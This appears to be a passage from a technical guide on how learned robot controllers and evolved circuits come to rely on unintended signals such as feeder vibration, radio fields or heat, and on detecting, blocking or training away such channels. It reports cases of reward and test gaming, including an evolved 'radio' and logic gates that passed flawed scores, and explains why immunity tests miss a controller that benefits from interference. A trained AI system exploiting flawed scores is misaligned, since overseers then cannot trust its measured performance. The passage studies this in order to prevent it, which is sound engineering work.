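A decoder, or probe, is a small model that learns to estimate some quantity from a controller's internal numbers. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a well-known early example from OpenAI. The hand's controller had a memory and trained in simulations that varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and the length of the time step. The controller never received these values. The researchers trained a decoder with 64 hidden units to predict from the memory whether each value was above or below average, then tested it on simulations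 with newly drawn values. At the start of a run, the decoder did little better than guessing. As the hand handled the cube for up to 120 steps, or about ten seconds, accuracy rose to more than 80% for some of the quantities.

A decoder might find the feeder's vibration in the arm controller's memory. Before drawing conclusions from that, the engineer should train a second decoder on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. Such a network still passes on much of its input, so if the second decoder does equally well, the controller's training may have contributed nothing.

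A poor decoding result can also be misleading. *SleepWalking* reports that decoders reading a layer just before the output of a walking robot's network explained 54% of the variation in the actual height of the ground, but 92% of the variation in the heights the network had itself reconstructed. The robot has no camera and learns about the ground only after touching it, so its estimate lags behind the truth. Similarly, a controller might act on an outdated or inaccurate estimate of the vibration, which a decoder trained on the true vibration would partly miss.

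The main limitation is that a controller can hold information without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Decoders identified the named object almost perfectly in the two models they examined. But one of them, GR00T N1.7, went for the original object in 96.5% of simulated trials and for the newly named one in 1.3%. On a real robot, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. (The decoders read the part of the network that processes the instruction's words, so their success is not very surprising. The robots' behaviour is.)

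Let h be the list of numbers in the controller's internal state. Suppose a decoder estimates the vibration as d·h, multiplying each number by a weight in d and adding the results, and the arm's command is w·h, with different weights w. The decoder can be perfect even if w·d is zero, in which case changing h along d changes the estimate but not the command. Training the decoder determines d but provides no information about w.

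### Editing the internal state

To find out whether the controller acts on the information, the engineer can change it inside the network and see what the arm does. The smallest edit that makes the decoder read a chosen value v is

h′ = h + (v − d·h) · d / (d·d)

and it changes the command by

(v − d·h) · (w·d) / (d·d)

which is zero if the controller doesn't act on that direction. In a real network the later layers are not a simple weighted sum, so the engineer runs the rest of the network on h′ and compares the actions.

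For the arm that relies on vibration alone, the engineer would leave the feeder running and set the internal estimate to its value for a still feeder. If the arm then reaches right as often as it does with the feeder off, the vibration affects its choice through this part of the state. If the arm's behavior doesn't change, the controller may not use the vibration, or it may store a second copy of the estimate elsewhere. The engineer would also make edits of the same size in random directions to measure how much any such edit disturbs the arm. The engineer should train the decoder on trials in which the vibration and the part's position are unrelated. Otherwise, it may detect a general signal for "left bin" that also depends on the camera.

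*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes similar edits in working robots. Researchers activated small groups of internal neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow". This changed the height or speed of the robot's hand in simulation and also influenced the behaviour of a real UR5 arm. The paper presents this as causal evidence, and it is good evidence that those neurons can affect the motors. It does not show whether the robot relies on them when it normally moves up. Testing that requires suppressing the neurons during a normal run.

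*RoboIRS* (2026) builds a "steering vector" from internal activity recorded in successful and failed runs, then applies it inside a robot model, without changing the model's weights, to raise success under unfamiliar conditions. To trace the feeder's influence, an engineer could instead sort the runs by whether the feeder was on, keeping the part's position the same, and use the average difference in activity between the two groups as the vector. Sorting by success would mix the effect of the feeder's vibration with every other cause of failure.

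Controllers with memory need extra care. The OpenAI researchers wiped their simulated hand's memory in the middle of a run, and the hand took longer to flip the cube until it recovered. This shows that the memory was useful, but not which of its contents were. When the researchers instead kept the memory and suddenly changed the simulated physics, the hand failed more often than after a wipe. Outdated information seems to have been worse than no information, which suggests that the controller was acting on it. However, the sudden change in physics could have caused some of the failures by itself.

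An edit to memory may also fade before it can affect anything. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, disturbed the memories of controllers trained on mazes and simple video games, and the memories soon returned to their usual cycle. They measured this with λ, the average logarithm of the factor by which the gap between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one grows at each step. In trained controllers λ was mostly negative, so the gap shrank. If λ were −0.05, half of an edit would be gone after about 14 steps. An engineer who edits the arm's memory once and sees no effect could easily be wrong to conclude that the vibration is irrelevant. Repeating the edit at every step until the arm has chosen a bin is safer.

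Knowing that a part matters also doesn't show what it does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts an experiment on the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor with a fully known design. Disabling certain transistors stopped one video game but not another because the transistors performed general operations that only the first game needed. They were not specific to that game. Likewise, a neuron whose removal stops the arm from following the feeder might handle all accelerometer data. The engineer can check by removing the neuron and testing whether the arm still reacts to an ordinary jolt. The grey cell whose loss had crippled Thompson's circuit was also misleading, because it looked central to measuring time.

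## Removing or declaring the channel in hardware

An engineer who has traced a feeder's vibration to an arm's accelerometer can block the vibration or make it too weak to be useful. Alternatively, the engineer can let the controller use it, list it as an input and fit a proper sensor for it. Blocking is usually better when the signal comes from the surroundings, because the next building may not have it. Either way, the controller needs retraining, since an arm that chose its bin by vibration alone will have no basis for choosing once the vibration stops.

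### How much isolation is enough

The obvious way to block a feeder's vibration is to stand the feeder on rubber mounts. If f₀ is the frequency at which the feeder bounces naturally on its mounts, they reduce a faster vibration of frequency f by a factor of roughly

(f/f₀)² − 1

To weaken the 50 Hz vibration by a factor of 10, the mounts need a natural frequency, f₀, of about 15 Hz. They have that frequency if the feeder's weight compresses them by about 1.1 mm.

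In the original example, the vibration was a tenth as strong as the sensor's noise, and one second of readings with a known phase gave an accuracy of 0.87. Isolation that weakens the vibration by a factor of 10 cuts the accuracy to 0.54. But the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of readings, so taking 100 times as many readings, over 100 seconds, brings the accuracy back to 0.87.

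| Vibration weakened by | After 1 s | After 4 s | After 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The last column assumes steady conditions, which may not hold. The part has to stay in its bin for 100 seconds, and the controller has to be able to combine readings over that time. A frequency error of 0.01 Hz adds up to a whole cycle in 100 seconds, and the European mains frequency commonly wanders by more than that. A controller could cope by measuring the vibration's strength in each second separately and adding the results, but then 100 seconds gives only about 0.55, and reaching 0.87 takes more than two hours. Moderate isolation can therefore make a channel useless in practice without removing it.

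The designer can also calculate the isolation needed from the longest time the controller could collect the signal. Keeping the accuracy at 0.51 requires an isolation factor of about 90 over four seconds and about 450 over 100 seconds. With simple mounts, a factor of 90 means a natural frequency near 5 Hz and 9 mm of compression, which may be too unsteady for a feeder.

Mounts with f₀ at 15 Hz also amplify vibration below about 21 Hz. Vibration can bypass the mounts through a stiff cable or air hose, and sound can bypass them through the air. It is generally better to put the feeder on mounts than the arm, because the arm would rock on soft mounts whenever it moved. Isolating the accelerometer itself would block the motion it is there to measure.

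### Filtering before and after sampling

Isolation works in the example because the noise arises inside the accelerometer, so the mounts weaken the vibration signal without reducing the noise. A software filter acts on both. If a program multiplies every reading by 0.1, the vibration and the noise both become ten times smaller, and a neural network can undo the change by making one weight ten times larger.

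A filter aimed at 50 Hz has the same weakness. If it reduces everything near 50 Hz by a factor of 100, it weakens the vibration and the noise equally. Detection depends on the ratio between them at that frequency, so an ideal detector would still be right 87% of the time after one second, since 32-bit arithmetic keeps enough digits to preserve the weakened signal. Training might take longer because the pattern is weaker.

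The filter becomes effective when the program discards readings after filtering. Suppose the filter removes most of the signal above 20 Hz, again cutting 50 Hz by a factor of 100, and the program passes on only 40 readings a second instead of 1,000. Aliasing moves what remains of the vibration to 10 Hz, where the accelerometer's noise is still at full strength. The network can no longer separate the vibration from the noise, and its accuracy after one second is about 0.504.

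If the sensor itself samples slowly, the filter has to come before sampling. In the earlier example, a conveyor's 203 Hz vibration appeared as a 3 Hz sway. A standard second-order analogue filter with a 20 Hz cutoff reduces the vibration, and therefore the false sway, by a factor of about 100. It also delays the signal from real movements by about 11 milliseconds, which can matter for a robot that has to balance.

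Such a filter does not remove vibration below its cutoff or the steady shift caused by vibration rectification, which arises in the sensing element before the signal reaches the filter. Isolating the sensor from vibration, or using one with a smaller rectification coefficient, reduces that shift.

### Shields, wiring and power supplies

A metal box keeps out a changing magnetic field because the field drives currents in the metal that oppose it. The field drops by a factor of 2.7 for every "skin depth" of metal it crosses. For copper, the skin depth is about 0.07 mm at 1 MHz and 9 mm at 50 Hz. A copper box 1 mm thick therefore stops radio-frequency interference almost completely, but it barely reduces mains hum and doesn't block the Earth's steady field. Reducing slow fields requires special nickel-iron alloys or more distance from the source. Twisting a sensor's two wires together also reduces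 interference, because neighbouring twists pick up opposite voltages that cancel.

Most real shielding boxes leak through their openings. A slot passes radio waves freely once its length approaches half a wavelength, which is 17 cm for an RFID tag reader at 866 MHz. Any cable that enters the box can carry interference inside unless it passes through a filter at the wall. A shield can't go between a Hall-effect chip and the magnets in a robot's fingertip, since the chip works by sensing those magnets.

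Grounding faults are cheaper to fix. If a force sensor shares a 0.01-ohm return wire with a motor drawing 10 amps, the motor's current produces 0.1 volts across the wire, about ten times the full-range signal of a typical strain-gauge bridge. A good amplifier rejects most of this voltage, and separate return wires that meet at a single point avoid it.

The same goes for power. On the 24-volt robot described earlier, a heavily loaded motor pulled the shared supply down by 1 volt. An ordinary regulator reduces slow dips by a factor of 1,000, which would leave 1 millivolt. That is a 0.02% error for a bridge running on 5 volts, and measuring the bridge's output as a fraction of its supply removes most of it. Giving the sensors a separate battery means they no longer share a supply with the motor. None of these measures prevents the motor from heating the sensor or exposing it to a magnetic field.

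### Temperature compensation

Software that corrects a reading for temperature leaves part of the error. Suppose a force sensor drifts by 0.1% of its range per degree. Warming by 20 °C shifts its readings by 2%, and a correction that removes 90% of the shift leaves 0.2%. If each reading has 1% noise, the remaining shift is too small to detect in a single reading. Averaging 1,000 readings taken with an empty gripper reduces the noise to about 0.03%, which makes the shift easy to detect.

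Zeroing the sensor just before every grasp works better. A motor that warms the sensor by 20 °C in an hour warms it by less than 0.06 °C in a ten-second grasp, which shifts the reading by about 0.006% of its range. Zeroing removes the accumulated drift from which a controller could infer how long the robot has been working, but not the effect of heating during the grasp, such as from a hot part.

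The thermometer's reading should not be an input to the network, because it would give the controller a clean temperature signal in place of a faint one.

### Fixed timing and clocked logic

The program can prevent irregular delays from carrying information to the controller by holding every message until a fixed time after its capture, say 20 milliseconds, whether it arrived after 1 millisecond or 19. It can also release motor commands on a fixed schedule and calculate speeds from the true capture times. The drawback is that the controller always works with data 20 milliseconds old.

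A controller that observes for long enough could still tell a busy network from a quiet one by the messages that miss the deadline, provided the program lets it detect a missing message. In the simple queue model used earlier, messages on a link at 95% load take 2.4 milliseconds on average, and about one in 4,000 takes more than 20. At 100 messages a second, that is about one late message every 40 seconds. At half load, late messages practically never occur.

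Clocked digital logic keeps heat and supply noise from affecting the computation while the chip stays within its rated temperature and voltage. Beyond those limits, errors appear abruptly. Clocking does not block the feeder's vibration, which enters the logic as data. In evolved circuits, clocking may remove the behaviour along with the channel, as it did with Thompson's wall-avoiding robot.

### Declaring the channel

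Sometimes the designer should have wanted the unlisted signal. An arm with no force sensor can detect contact through its motor current, because a motor needs more current to push against something. Contact is part of the task and will occur in every building where the arm works. The current measurement can't be removed, because the motor drive needs it. It makes more sense to declare a channel like this, which means listing the quantity as an input, measuring it properly, stating the range in which it is valid and checking it in service.

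Friction can make motor current a misleading measure of contact force. For example, if a joint's motor and gearbox produce 10 newton-metres per amp, a 10-newton push on the hand, half a metre away, adds 0.5 amps. If stiff grease adds 0.3 amps on a cold morning, the current rises as much as it would under a 6-newton push. A torque sensor on the output side of the gearbox avoids most of this error because it measures the load after the friction. The specification can then give limits, such as contact forces from 5 to 50 newtons and joint temperatures from 10 to 40 °C, and the designer can test the controller at both ends of each range.

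Monitoring software can check the new torque sensor against the old motor-current signal. The two should agree once the software has allowed for friction, and a growing gap means that one of them is drifting. With 100 comparisons a second and independent, normally distributed errors, an alarm set at four standard deviations would go off by chance every two or three minutes. Averaging over one second makes the errors ten times smaller. An alarm set at five standard deviations of that average responds to a gap one-eighth as large and gives a false alarm about once in 20 days. Either alarm can still miss an error that affects both signals equally, such as a fault in a shared power supply.

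The requirements are stricter if the contact might be with a person. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 limits force and pressure, and distinguishes clamping a hand so that it can't escape from pushing an arm that is free to move away. A motor current reading that is good enough to seat a part in a fixture may be far too uncertain to enforce such a limit.

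The feeder is different because its vibration is an accident of one machine, but it reveals that the left bin holds a part, which is useful to know anywhere. The designer can put a light beam across each bin as a declared sensor for this, and also isolate the feeder's vibration. If the beam is reliable, the vibration has almost no value of information. It also helps to leave one accelerometer on the bench that records vibration but is not connected to the controller. If the robot starts failing after a move, the log will show whether the surroundings changed.

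### What immunity tests require

Electromagnetic immunity tests expose equipment to interference and check that it keeps working. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general test standard for industrial sites. Department of Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 61000-6-2:2009* (2009) reproduces the 2005 edition, which IEC (2016) has replaced, so some current test levels may differ.

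The 2005 text calls for a radio field of 10 volts per metre from 80 MHz to 1 GHz, apart from some broadcast bands, and weaker fields up to 2.7 GHz. It also includes electrostatic sparks, voltage dips and, for equipment sensitive to magnetism, a mains-frequency magnetic field of 30 amps per metre. That is about 38 microtesla, a little less than the Earth's field. The results have to meet one of three criteria:

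- A: performance stays above a stated level during and after the test.
- B: performance may drop during the test but recovers afterwards.
- C: a function may fail temporarily if it recovers by itself or an operator can restore it.

The manufacturer states the level, or a permissible loss of performance. Equipment that becomes dangerous fails whatever its criterion.

These tests help find couplings, but they don't cover all operating conditions. The laboratory applies one kind of interference at a time, at a single temperature and normally at the rated supply voltage. According to the text, the field from a nearby hand-held transmitter may also exceed the test levels. A tag reader at the usual European limit of 2 watts produces about 10 volts per metre at 1 metre and over 30 volts per metre at 30 cm, so an arm working beside one could receive three times the test field.

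VDE Verlag's *DIN EN 61000-6-7* (2015) describes tests for equipment that performs a safety function, in addition to the normal ones. These tests introduce a criterion called "defined state", which covers how the equipment fails as well as whether it fails. IEC (2017) adopts the same criterion for industrial safety equipment and extends the radio test to 6 GHz. IEC (2014) states that no practical amount of testing alone can show that such equipment is safe, and also calls for design measures and analysis.

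### Robot and machinery rules

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition is its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application and its cell, from design through commissioning and maintenance to disposal. A feeder's vibration is a property of the cell, so the robot's manufacturer may never encounter it, and the company that installs the cell is in a better position to look for it.

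One change in the new edition affects monitoring. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation firm KEBA, an engineer explains that the old edition required "category 3" safety circuits, in which one fault must not disable the safety function. The new edition drops this requirement if dangerous failures are rare enough. Two separate circuits protect well against a broken part, but interference that reaches both can cause errors in both, so neither approach fully addresses a shared coupling.

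Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the earlier directive in the European Union from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Older summaries may give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions. In January 2026, industry bodies asked to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027 (CECIMO, *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*, 2026), but EUROGIP's August note still gives January 2027 for the regulation as a whole.

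The safety requirements in the EU regulation, as amended to May 2026, relate to several of the couplings described here. Control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences" to a degree that suits the risks. Fluctuations in the power supply or network connection must not create hazards, and external radiation must not interfere with the machine's operation. The section on vibration covers what a machine emits, so it applies more directly to the feeder than to the arm. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must stay within a defined task and movement space.

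The regulation also requires a manufacturer to eliminate a hazard or reduce it by design first, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risk. A line in the manual saying that the robot needs its original feeder would therefore be a poor remedy if the robot could move dangerously with a different one.

But these requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. An arm that reaches into the wrong bin behind a fence wastes time without endangering anyone. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI that serves as a safety component and machinery that itself counts as high-risk AI, so they may not cover an ordinary bin-picking controller.

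### Would a malfunction test catch a controller that benefits?

Immunity testing would probably not reveal that a controller relies on interference, except by luck. The directive on electromagnetic compatibility, in the European Union (2018) text, defines a disturbance as something that may degrade performance, and immunity as performing as intended without degradation. Criteria A, B and C set only a minimum level of performance, so a controller that does better because of interference still meets them, although one could argue that a robot guided by stray radio waves isn't performing "as intended".

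Suppose a tag reader beside the left bin transmits whenever that bin holds a part, and its field shifts the arm's force reading. The controller has learned to choose a bin from this shift alone, and in the factory it is right 87% of the time. In a test chamber without the reader, it is right 50% of the time. When the laboratory switches on a steady test field, the arm may start to favour the left bin, but if parts are equally likely to be in either bin, it is still right 50% of the time. A tester who compares performance with the field on and off therefore finds no loss. Only a tester who ran the real task in the chamber with the field off and compared the result with the factory's 87% would notice the drop.

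If the laboratory includes the reader as auxiliary equipment, the arm scores 87% and passes at most frequencies. A test field that imitates the reader could lower the score to 50%, but detecting the drop would take repeated reaches at each frequency. Going from 80 MHz to 1 GHz in the usual 1% steps takes about 250 steps. Even one ten-second reach per step takes 42 minutes, and a single wrong reach is weak evidence when the arm normally errs 13% of the time. If the tester did notice the drop, it would look like ordinary susceptibility. The natural repair, a better shield, would also block the reader's signal, and the arm would then perform at chance in the factory.

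An intervention test on the real task with the neighbouring machines' own signals on and off would show that this controller responds to them, provided the tester treats a clear difference in either direction as a finding. The immunity standards don't require this test, but they don't prevent a manufacturer from adding it or a buyer from requiring it in the contract.

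## Training so that the channel does not pay

Designers cannot block every coupling. An arm may need its accelerometer, which will pick up vibration from a feeder on the same floor. The designer can instead change the training so that a controller scores no better by using the vibration than by ignoring it. In the simplest version, a coin toss before each trial decides whether the feeder's vibrator runs. Thompson tried a related idea on evolved circuits in the 1990s, when he had a circuit that suited one patch of one chip and wanted one that worked on any.

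### Scoring each circuit on several chips

Thompson proposed this in the same 1996 paper that described the tone discriminator. He would test every candidate on about ten chips of one model, taken from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the chips would have different supply voltages. He would score each candidate on how well it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run side by side, so testing would take no longer than with one chip. He warned that the plan might fail, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions.

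A circuit's operational envelope is the range of conditions in which it must work. Whitley and colleagues credit Thompson's *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) with an apparatus for imposing one, the "Evolvatron". According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, his envelope covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. Thompson continued evolving the final population from the tone experiment on five chips held at the limits of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

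This is encouraging next to Whitley and colleagues' pulse circuit, which evolved on a single chip and failed on all three others they tried. But the review's phrase, "a level of robustness", is vague, and Gordon and Bentley's account of the experiment doesn't include the circuits' performance on a sixth chip, which a manufacturer would want to know. That figure may be in Thompson's 1998 paper or in Thompson and Layzell's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Gordon and Bentley also note that a similar approach had not worked for Miller, who wanted circuits to generalise across input cases rather than physical conditions.

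Five chips are a small sample of the envelope. If each of the seven conditions had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips would cover 4% of them. How the scores are combined also matters. A circuit that scores 1.0 on four chips and 0.5 on the fifth averages 0.9. A circuit that scores 0.88 on every chip is the better product, but only a rule that counts the worst score would rank it higher. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, credit Horrocks with the first attempt to evolve circuits under many manufacturing variations, and he used the average.

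An advantage of real chips over a list of simulated variations is that they differ in ways nobody has thought of. But chips in the same room are exposed to the same signals. If Layzell had scored his circuits on ten boards at once, all ten would have received radio signals from the same PCs, and the evolved radio might have done well on every board. An envelope of test conditions keeps circuits from relying on a room's signals only if it includes different rooms, or the same room with its equipment switched on and off.

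### Scoring in simulation and in hardware

Some of the circuits that Stoica and colleagues evolved on a real chip behaved differently in simulation, as Thompson's had, and some that they evolved in simulation failed on the chip. They responded with "mixtrinsic" evolution, which tests candidates both in simulation and in hardware. In one version, every candidate runs in both and receives a combined score. In another, each candidate is randomly assigned to one or the other in each generation, so candidates that do badly in either die out over many generations.

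Tests in simulation and on hardware each rule out exploits that the other allows. The evolved radio would have had nothing to amplify in a simulator that did not model the laboratory's PCs. Hardware tests expose circuits that exploit a fault in the simulator. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits that Koza and colleagues evolved in simulation but could not build, because simulators often permit extremely high currents.

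With mixed scoring, the circuit can use only physics that the simulator includes. Thompson's tone discriminator never worked in simulation, despite a determined effort, so mixed scoring would have eliminated it along with the radio. That restriction may be worth accepting for a product that has to work on any chip.

According to Gordon and Bentley, Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and in hardware, to find innovative designs. An inspector could search for unspecified channels the same way. Anything the search found would be a physical effect that the simulator lacked and that training could find.

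### Jakobi's rule

Jakobi turns the same idea into a rule for evolving robot controllers in simulation, which is to make unreliable anything the controller should not rely on. He divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the features of the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs. Everything else is an "implementation aspect", included only because the program has to do something at that point. Implementation aspects vary randomly from trial to trial, enough that a controller relying on any of them scores badly. Base-set features also vary, but only enough to cover the differences between the model and reality.

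In a simulation of the bin-picking arm, the base set would include the positions of the bins and the appearance of the parts. The implementation aspects would include the two simulator quirks mentioned earlier, jitter in resting parts and an extra step to place a part on the left. The designer would randomise both quirks without having to work out whether either one reaches the controller.

Jakobi's rule calls for more variation than reality contains in anything the designer doesn't want the controller to depend on, whereas an accurate simulation only matches reality. Garvie and colleagues set their simulator's noise to match repeated measurements of their robot's wheel speeds and infrared readings, and their controllers transferred to the real robot. Realistic noise helps a controller cope with poor sensors, but it doesn't hide a cue that is stronger than the noise.

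The rule is easier to apply in a simulator, because every aspect of it is set in code that somebody can find and randomise. In a real workplace, the designer can randomise the feeder but can hardly randomise the weather.

### Varying the vibration is not enough

Random variation removes a cue's value only if it breaks the link between the cue and the correct action. The table shows the best accuracy the arm could reach under each of four training arrangements, using only one second of vibration readings and a known phase.

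| How the vibrator runs during training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only when the left bin is loaded | 0.87 |
| The same, at half, normal or double strength at random | 0.83 |
| The same, but disconnected in half the trials at random | 0.68 |
| On or off by coin toss, whichever bin is loaded | 0.50 |

Changing the vibration's strength barely helps, because vibration of any strength still means that the part is on the left. When the vibrator is disconnected half the time, a feeder that isn't vibrating is ambiguous, but a vibrating one still means that the part is on the left. (With a perfect detector, the third figure would be 0.75.) The coin toss makes vibration equally common with both bins, so the controller can't infer the bin from it, however strong the vibration is or however long the controller listens. Rubber mounts are less effective, because a controller that listens long enough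 can undo their effect by averaging.

Xing and colleagues found the same difference with robots. Adding camera positions did not help when each task was still recorded from its own positions, but recording a third object from both positions did. When new recordings are impractical, changing the training method can also help. Kim and colleagues found this in simulation, though many failures remained.

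A partial coin toss has a curious effect. Suppose the vibrator follows the coin in a share r of the trials and follows the left bin in the rest. Vibration then points to the correct bin in 1 − r/2 of the trials. If the arm also has a camera that is right 95% of the time, the camera deserves more trust than even perfectly measured vibration once

1 − r/2 < 0.95

which means once r exceeds 10%. From then on, the best controller never lets the vibration overrule the camera, and the value of information is zero.

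That calculation assumes the camera is equally reliable in every trial. Real images are sometimes dark or blocked, and early in training the network can't yet interpret them. In those trials the vibration is still the best clue unless r is 100%, so it's safer to toss the coin every time.

The coin toss is also best used from the start, though introducing it later can still work. It reverses the cue in half the trials, which lowers the success rate of a controller that learned to combine camera and vibration to about 76%. A camera-only controller would succeed 95% of the time. By the earlier rule of thumb, about 54 trials with each controller are enough to distinguish that difference from chance, so further training strongly favors dropping the vibration.

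In a small data set, choosing the vibration by coin flip can leave it correlated with the correct bin by chance. Over 50 demonstrations, a fair coin can easily agree with the correct bin as rarely as 36% of the time or as often as 64%, and a network that learns by imitation may pick up that correlation. Recording each combination of bin and vibration equally often avoids this.

The vibration may still have one legitimate use. If it shakes the camera, a controller can use the accelerometer to judge how far to trust the picture. This should remain useful in another building because the information is about the camera, not the bin.

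### Noise in each reading and an offset in each trial

The timing of the random variation also matters. The reading of the force sensor described earlier drifts by 2% of its range as the motor warms. If training adds fresh noise to every reading, a controller with memory can average the noise away and still detect the drift.

A random offset that stays the same throughout a trial is much harder to remove than noise that changes with each reading. Suppose the training program draws an offset between −10% and +10% of the sensor's range before each trial and adds it to every reading. The controller can then correctly guess whether the sensor is cold or warm at most 55% of the time, however many readings it takes. The arm can still measure contact force by comparing readings from before and after it touches something.

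Like zeroing the sensor before each grasp, a constant offset does nothing about heating during the grasp.

### When random variation teaches a robot to sense more

Designers who train robots in simulation commonly vary friction, payload, motor strength and similar quantities, a practice called domain randomisation. The walking robots and the cube-turning hand described earlier learned to infer some of what varied rather than ignore it all.

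If motor strength never changed in the simulator, a controller would gain nothing by sensing it. When it varies, a weak motor needs a larger command than a strong one, so a controller that can tell them apart scores higher. Randomly varying a quantity that changes the best action therefore encourages the controller to sense it, whereas a cue that merely accompanies the right answer stops being useful when it varies independently of that answer.

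Heat weakens a motor, so the best command depends on it, but heat can also identify the task, as in the earlier example of morning and afternoon recordings. If every task is recorded with both cold and warm motors, heat no longer identifies the task, but the best command still depends on it. That is probably what the designer wants, but testers should expect the robot to still respond to heat in an intervention test.

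### Charging for information

The methods so far require someone to name the cue, or at least to vary it. An information penalty tries to do without that by charging the controller for everything it takes from its sensors. Let o be an observation and z the internal summary from which the controller computes its action. Training then maximises

expected total reward − β · Σ I(o ; z)

where I(o ; z) is the mutual information, the number of bits that z reveals about o, summed over the time steps. The constant β is the price of a bit in units of reward. Programs can seldom calculate I exactly, but they can use a limit that it never exceeds:

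I(o ; z) ≤ average of D( p(z|o) ‖ q(z) )

Here p(z|o) is the network's distribution of summaries for one observation, q is a fixed reference distribution, and D measures how much the two distributions differ. The network can reduce this penalty by making its summaries noisier or more alike.

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) added a penalty of this kind to reinforcement learning in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*. Their simulated tasks included grasping objects using depth images and catching a ball using colour images. The resulting controllers were often much less sensitive to sensor noise and irrelevant changes in the scene than controllers trained in the standard way.

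Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) made the charge depend on prediction in *Robust Predictable Control*. The controller also learns a model m of how its own summary will change, and at each step it receives

reward − λ · [ log p(z′|o′) − log m(z′|z, a) ]

where o′ and z′ are the next observation and summary, a is the action and λ sets the price. An observation that only confirms the prediction costs nothing. When limited to 0.3 bits per observation, their method earned up to five times the reward of an ordinary bottleneck.

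Neither penalty is well suited to discouraging use of the feeder's vibration. A controller that chooses between two bins by camera alone needs one bit per reach. One that combines camera and vibration also needs one bit, but it succeeds 96.4% of the time instead of 95%. The reward is higher for the same penalty, so the penalty does nothing to discourage using the vibration. The prediction-based version may even favour it, because a steady hum is very predictable. The controller is penalised for first detecting the hum, but hardly at all for continuing to rely on it.

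Setting a separate information penalty for each sensor works better. Beyond what the camera already provides, the vibration changes the arm's choice in about 3% of reaches, which amounts to 0.19 bits and adds 0.014 to the reward. If accelerometer information is penalized at 0.15 per bit and camera information is not penalized, the penalty for using the vibration is 0.028, twice the gain. Using the vibration only in the clearest cases reduces the penalty, but it still exceeds the gain.

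However, the arm also needs the accelerometer to detect collisions. The same penalty applies to that information, so if collisions are rare in training, the controller may learn to ignore it too.

### Removing a named quantity

If the designer knows which quantity is unwanted, training can target it directly. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the quantity v (whether the feeder is running, say) from the controller's internal summary z. The controller's training rewards success at the task and subtracts a penalty for the adversary's success:

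expected reward − λ · ( H(v) − adversary's average error )

H(v) is the uncertainty about v before looking at z. It is one bit for a feeder that runs half the time. The error is the adversary's average log loss, also in bits. The two networks train in turn, so the adversary keeps learning to detect whatever trace of v remains.

The bracket never exceeds the true information about v in z, and may be much smaller if the adversary is weak. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better adversary might still find the feeder. An engineer should check by training several fresh decoders after the controller is finished. An intervention test on the arm is better still, since information can remain in a network without affecting its actions.

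The problem is more serious if the feeder runs exactly when the left bin is loaded. Any information about which bin holds the part then also reveals whether the feeder is running. To defeat the adversary completely, the controller would have to discard what it sees through the camera too, and then guess which bin to use. Giving the adversary the correct bin as an extra input and penalising only what z adds does not solve this. With a perfect correlation z can add nothing, so the penalty is zero and the controller goes on using the vibration.

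Adversarial removal therefore needs some recordings in which the feeder and the bin do not match. With enough of these, a designer could simply train on a balanced set, so the adversary is most useful when such recordings exist but are too few to balance the data.

### Repairing the reward

Sometimes using the channel raises the score because the score rewards the wrong thing. The evolved radio's score included a reward for amplitude, which an amplifier can produce as easily as an oscillator can. Stoica and colleagues found several lesser-known cases in logic gates they evolved in simulation.

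One NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high, gave the correct output when the inputs changed within microseconds but the wrong one when the test lasted for seconds. Such gates worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge drained away. Engineers would not normally specify that a logic gate must also work slowly, and the score did not include this requirement. Running each test for long enough prevented this. An OR gate scored well when its inputs were tested in one fixed order, but its output fell very slowly after input changes that the order left out. Testing every change in a two-input gate took seven steps instead of four.

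An evolved AND gate gave a poor output when it had to drive a copy of itself. One remedy was to test each gate with such a copy attached. Another was to let inputs connect only to the transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no current. This cut the time needed to evolve gates that can drive one another by nearly a factor of ten. Closing a route in the design, where possible, removes the need to test for it in every trial.

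With improved tests, the group evolved a gate that works as a NAND or a NOR depending on its supply voltage, and had it made in silicon. Its measured behaviour agreed well with the simulation. It also worked with the supply voltage 10% too high or too low and from −20 to 200 °C, although evolution had used only the nominal values. So a circuit can become robust without being evolved across an envelope of conditions. However, the researchers say that most but not all of their solutions passed such checks, and that nobody can safely assume anything about performance outside the tested points.

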